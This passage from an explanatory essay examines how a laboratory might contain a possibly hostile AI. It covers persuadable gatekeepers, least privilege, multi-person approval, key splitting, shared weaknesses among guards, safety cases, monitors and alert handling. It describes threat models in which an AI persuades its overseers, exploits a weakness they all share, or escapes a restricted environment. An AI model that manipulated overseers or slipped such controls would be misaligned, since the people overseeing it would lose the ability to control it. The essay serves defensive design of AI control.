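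The second claim assumes that the overseer fails to resist persuasion. The director can test it by having testers play a hostile AI and telling her to do whatever they ask that is within her power. The laboratory records the worst result. The testers should also attack the software and hardware, since a hostile AI might. If the worst they can do is ruin a day's work, her judgement hardly matters. If they get a network connection because she agreed to make one, only her judgement was preventing it.

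*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends a similar handicap when testing defences against people who misuse a model. It gives the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers do. It also recommends that the testers work separately from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

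Limiting the damage from a wrong decision can protect a laboratory more than having a very reliable gatekeeper. If a wrong decision would cost 10 million dollars, and the gatekeeper has a 1% chance of making one in a year, the expected annual loss is 100,000 dollars. If the laboratory caps the damage at 50,000 dollars, it loses less even if she makes one wrong decision every year.

The cap also depends on assumptions, such as that the operating system enforces the limits on the display program. But engineers can test that assumption by attacking the operating system as often as they like, and its defences won't be stronger than usual during a test.

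### Older rules for the locked room

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they wanted principles that would make the flaws fewer and less serious. They regarded the principles as warnings about where to look for trouble, and did not claim that following them all would make a design secure.

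One principle is least privilege, which also comes first in the Singapore list for AI agents. The gatekeeper only needs to type questions and read answers, so the director can take away her key to the cable cupboard. The AI could then persuade her completely and still not get a connection from her. The technicians need to replace disks but not read them, so they don't get the encryption key.

Another principle is to refuse access by default and list only what is allowed. Suppose a programmer wants to stop the AI's output from exploiting the display program. She could block a list of dangerous characters, or allow only the letters, digits and punctuation marks that an answer needs. If she forgets to block a dangerous character, nobody notices until something exploits the gap, but if she forgets to allow the semicolon, the gatekeeper soon complains. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that mistakes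 in a list of permissions tend to refuse access, which is safe and easy to detect. Refusing by default is especially helpful when nobody can list every possible attack.

They also recommend locks that need two keys, which different people can hold, so that deceiving or bribing one person is not enough. Their examples are bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the right command.

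Organisations apply the same idea to whole procedures, usually under the name separation of duties. They divide a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a clerk who requests a payment can't approve it. In the laboratory, the chemist might request a connection, the director and a safety officer might both have to approve it, and a technician who had no part in the decision might check the order with each of them before plugging in the cable. A forged order from the director would then fail unless the safety officer also approved it.

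Some permissions take the form of a secret, such as the key that decrypts the machine's disks when it restarts. Giving each of two people half of the key is a poor way to share it. Someone who holds four digits of an eight-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities to try, instead of 100 million.

A better method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let the key be 7, and choose a line that has height 7 at the starting point, such as

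y = 7 + 3x

The director gets the point where x is 1 and y is 10, the safety officer gets (2, 13), and a third colleague gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One alone can't, because lines through a single point can start at any height. Practical versions do the arithmetic with remainders, so that one point leaves every key exactly as likely as before. If one of the three is ill or loses her share, the other two can still restart the machine.

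Splitting a key into shares protects it only until two people enter their shares. The computer that combines them then holds the whole key, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. The key stays in memory while the machine is running, so splitting it protects the data on a stolen disk but does not stop the AI from communicating.

### Three guards in a row

Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring authorisation from several people and splitting secrets among them, to make it harder for an AI to gain access through people. They give no figures for how much this helps.

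Suppose that three people must all agree before anyone connects the machine, and that the AI has a 0.1 chance of persuading each of them. If the three chances are independent, it persuades all of them with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that in 5% of cases, one approach works on everyone. The AI might produce a false test result that convinces any competent reader, for example. Each guard still has a 0.1 chance of giving way overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases the chance for each must be about 0.053. The AI then persuades all three with probability

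0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

That is fifty times higher than the first figure, although no individual guard has become any easier to persuade.

| Guards who must all agree | Chance that the AI persuades them all, if independent | The same, if one approach works on everyone in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.0% |

In the last column, the second guard roughly halves the risk and the other eight barely reduce it further. A laboratory with three guards would gain more from reducing that 5% than from hiring a fourth. It could choose guards with different training and different managers. One guard might never read the AI's answers and only check that the reasons for a connection come from outside the laboratory. The AI couldn't persuade that guard directly, though it could work through a colleague it had already persuaded.

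Guards who know about one another can also become less careful, because each assumes the others have checked. And a persuader can exploit quarrels and loyalties among the guards, which isn't possible with a single gatekeeper.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's other argument, that persuasion risks detection, is less affected by shared weaknesses. If a guard who refuses the AI has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, the chance of a report is 45% when the AI approaches a single guard. When it approaches all three, the chance of at least one report is about 83% if the guards are independent and 81% if they share the 5% weakness. However, when the AI succeeds by exploiting the shared weakness, nobody reports it, because all three guards have been persuaded.

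The critic who doubted RAND's physical safeguards had a higher opinion of using several guards, but was not sure it would make a superintelligence's chance of success vanishingly small, as RAND hoped. The critic also objected that RAND seems to rely on AI improving slowly, since repeated security reviews could take years. Finally, RAND's proposal is meant to protect national infrastructure, and the critic doubted that anyone could put layers of guards around every power station, water supply and weapon that an AI might use against people. The last two objections are weaker for one laboratory with one machine and one cable cupboard, which could have its guards in place within weeks, but the first still applies in full. Nobody has measured how often an approach that persuades one careful person also persuades her colleagues, and the table shows that the result depends almost entirely on that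 number.

### What developers now say they should show

AI control researchers design oversight on the assumption that the model may be working against it. Shah and colleagues make this the second of two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue aims its developers never intended. The second is meant to prevent severe harm if the first fails, by treating the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who might be stealing. They also want few people to have unilateral access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

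They don't claim that this would hold against every possible AI. Their plan covers systems that could plausibly arise over the next few steps of development, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It relies on abilities growing without sudden jumps, so that developers can find a false assumption while the model is still too weak to do much with it.

Developers have begun to present such arguments as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* explains that aviation and nuclear power already use them. AISI applies the term to training AI models as well as deploying them.

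A safety case claims that an AI is safe in a particular context, so a safety case for the AI in the locked room would not show that the same AI is safe with an email account.

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. Developers can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, or they can accept that it is and use testers' failed attacks as evidence that the safeguards are good enough. Shah and colleagues think more research is needed to estimate overall risk from the difficulty of an attack. As models improve, developers can rely less on the first kind of safety case, and the evidence has to come from the safeguards.

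OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

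A Chinese news article, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail about who decides. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

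Several reviewers can each veto, but they all read the same document, so a misleading test result in it may mislead every one of them, as in the 5% of cases above. The dissent report is a sensible precaution because its author has a reason to distrust the evidence that the reviewers would otherwise all rely on.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it can't yet rely fully on a model's good behaviour during training, so it relies heavily on restricting what the model can reach. For now, it considers it responsible to train models without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the restricted environment, since these models are closer to the real adversary than a human tester is. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't depend on isolation alone.

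*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that people who write safety cases, whose task is to argue for safety, may reason towards the answer they want. It also quotes Joshua Clymer, who values safety cases mainly because writing them makes researchers think more clearly. He points out that a failure can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

If a model turns hostile in one task out of 100,000, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no hostile behaviour. Over 10 million tasks in deployment, the model would turn hostile about a hundred times. A safety case based on the model's test record would miss this. One based on limits to what the model can do has to show how much damage it could cause each time it turned hostile. Developers can investigate that by ordering a model to misbehave.

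The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would put the company far ahead of current practice. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models.

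### Where judgement comes back

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Even the strictest version of the locked room has several such opportunities.

Someone has to set the limits. If the director lets the chemist make ten grams of any compound the AI proposes, he has judged that ten grams of anything can't do serious harm, and for some compounds he would be wrong. Someone also has to grant exceptions, because the chemist will eventually need fifty grams for a good reason. A patient AI could give her a good reason every month. Each exception might be sensible, but after two years the limit would be gone without anyone having decided to remove it. The laboratory can slow this by making exceptions expire and by having people who never talk to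 the AI decide whether to grant them.

People also have to interpret alarms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work and can pause the model without relying on the user's judgement. The monitor then alerts the user, who examines what happened and decides whether the alarm was false and the model can continue.

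Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a stricter rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the September guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The principle of refusing by default thus also covers the people on duty, so a hostile model gains nothing if they are asleep, confused or undecided, and benefits only if someone confidently dismisses a real alarm.

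False alarms make staff more likely to miss a real alert. If one alert in 200 is real and each takes half an hour to examine, staff will spend 100 hours for each real problem they find, almost all of it on false alarms. People who do this for months get quicker at it. The laboratory could have a second person check a random sample of the dismissed alerts, including some it has planted, to estimate how many real ones its staff miss.

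Finally, somebody has to decide when to stop altogether. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had no clear thresholds for this. Companies' published safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk, or on when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The report adds that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. A director can choose a threshold better before an incident, when he can debate it with colleagues and nothing immediate is at stake. During an incident he will be under time pressure, perhaps with customers waiting and an AI offering an innocent explanation.

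So the laboratory still depends on people's judgement, but it has some control over who decides, when they decide, and how much damage a single mistake can do.

### What the limits cost

Some of these safeguards have almost no drawbacks. Taking away the gatekeeper's key to the cable cupboard, for example, doesn't affect her work, because she never needed the key.

Other safeguards require a lot of computing power, engineering work or time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The higher security standards took substantial engineering work and delayed research, and in August OpenAI had yet to move many training and testing jobs to safer environments. OpenAI says its requirements slow the release of new models, and it held one back in the autumn.

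Requiring several people's consent also blocks some legitimate requests. If each of three guards wrongly turns down one legitimate request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the laboratory loses about 27% of its legitimate requests. Letting any two of the three approve a request cuts that loss to about 3%, but then the AI has to persuade only two people. If it has an independent 10% chance of persuading each guard, its chance of success rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

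People work around rules that get in their way too often. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles so that users would apply protections routinely and correctly. If a restart needs two shares of the key and the machine crashes every night, someone will eventually write both shares on a card and tape it inside the cupboard. Fixing the crashes will then improve security more than adding a rule against writing down the shares.

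Competition makes these safeguards harder to sustain. Shah and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom on safety, so they want wide agreement on standards. A laboratory that delays its AI by three months may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its director will be more aware of the lost customers than of a breach the delay may have prevented.

The hardest limits to accept are those on the work the AI was built for. If the laboratory restricted the chemist to compounds that an independent team has already studied, it would be fairly safe from new poisons but would get no new medicines. Small batches, outside tests and a delay before anyone makes more would keep part of the benefit. How long to wait depends on what the compound might do, which the chemist doesn't fully know, and on how much she trusts the AI's explanation of it.
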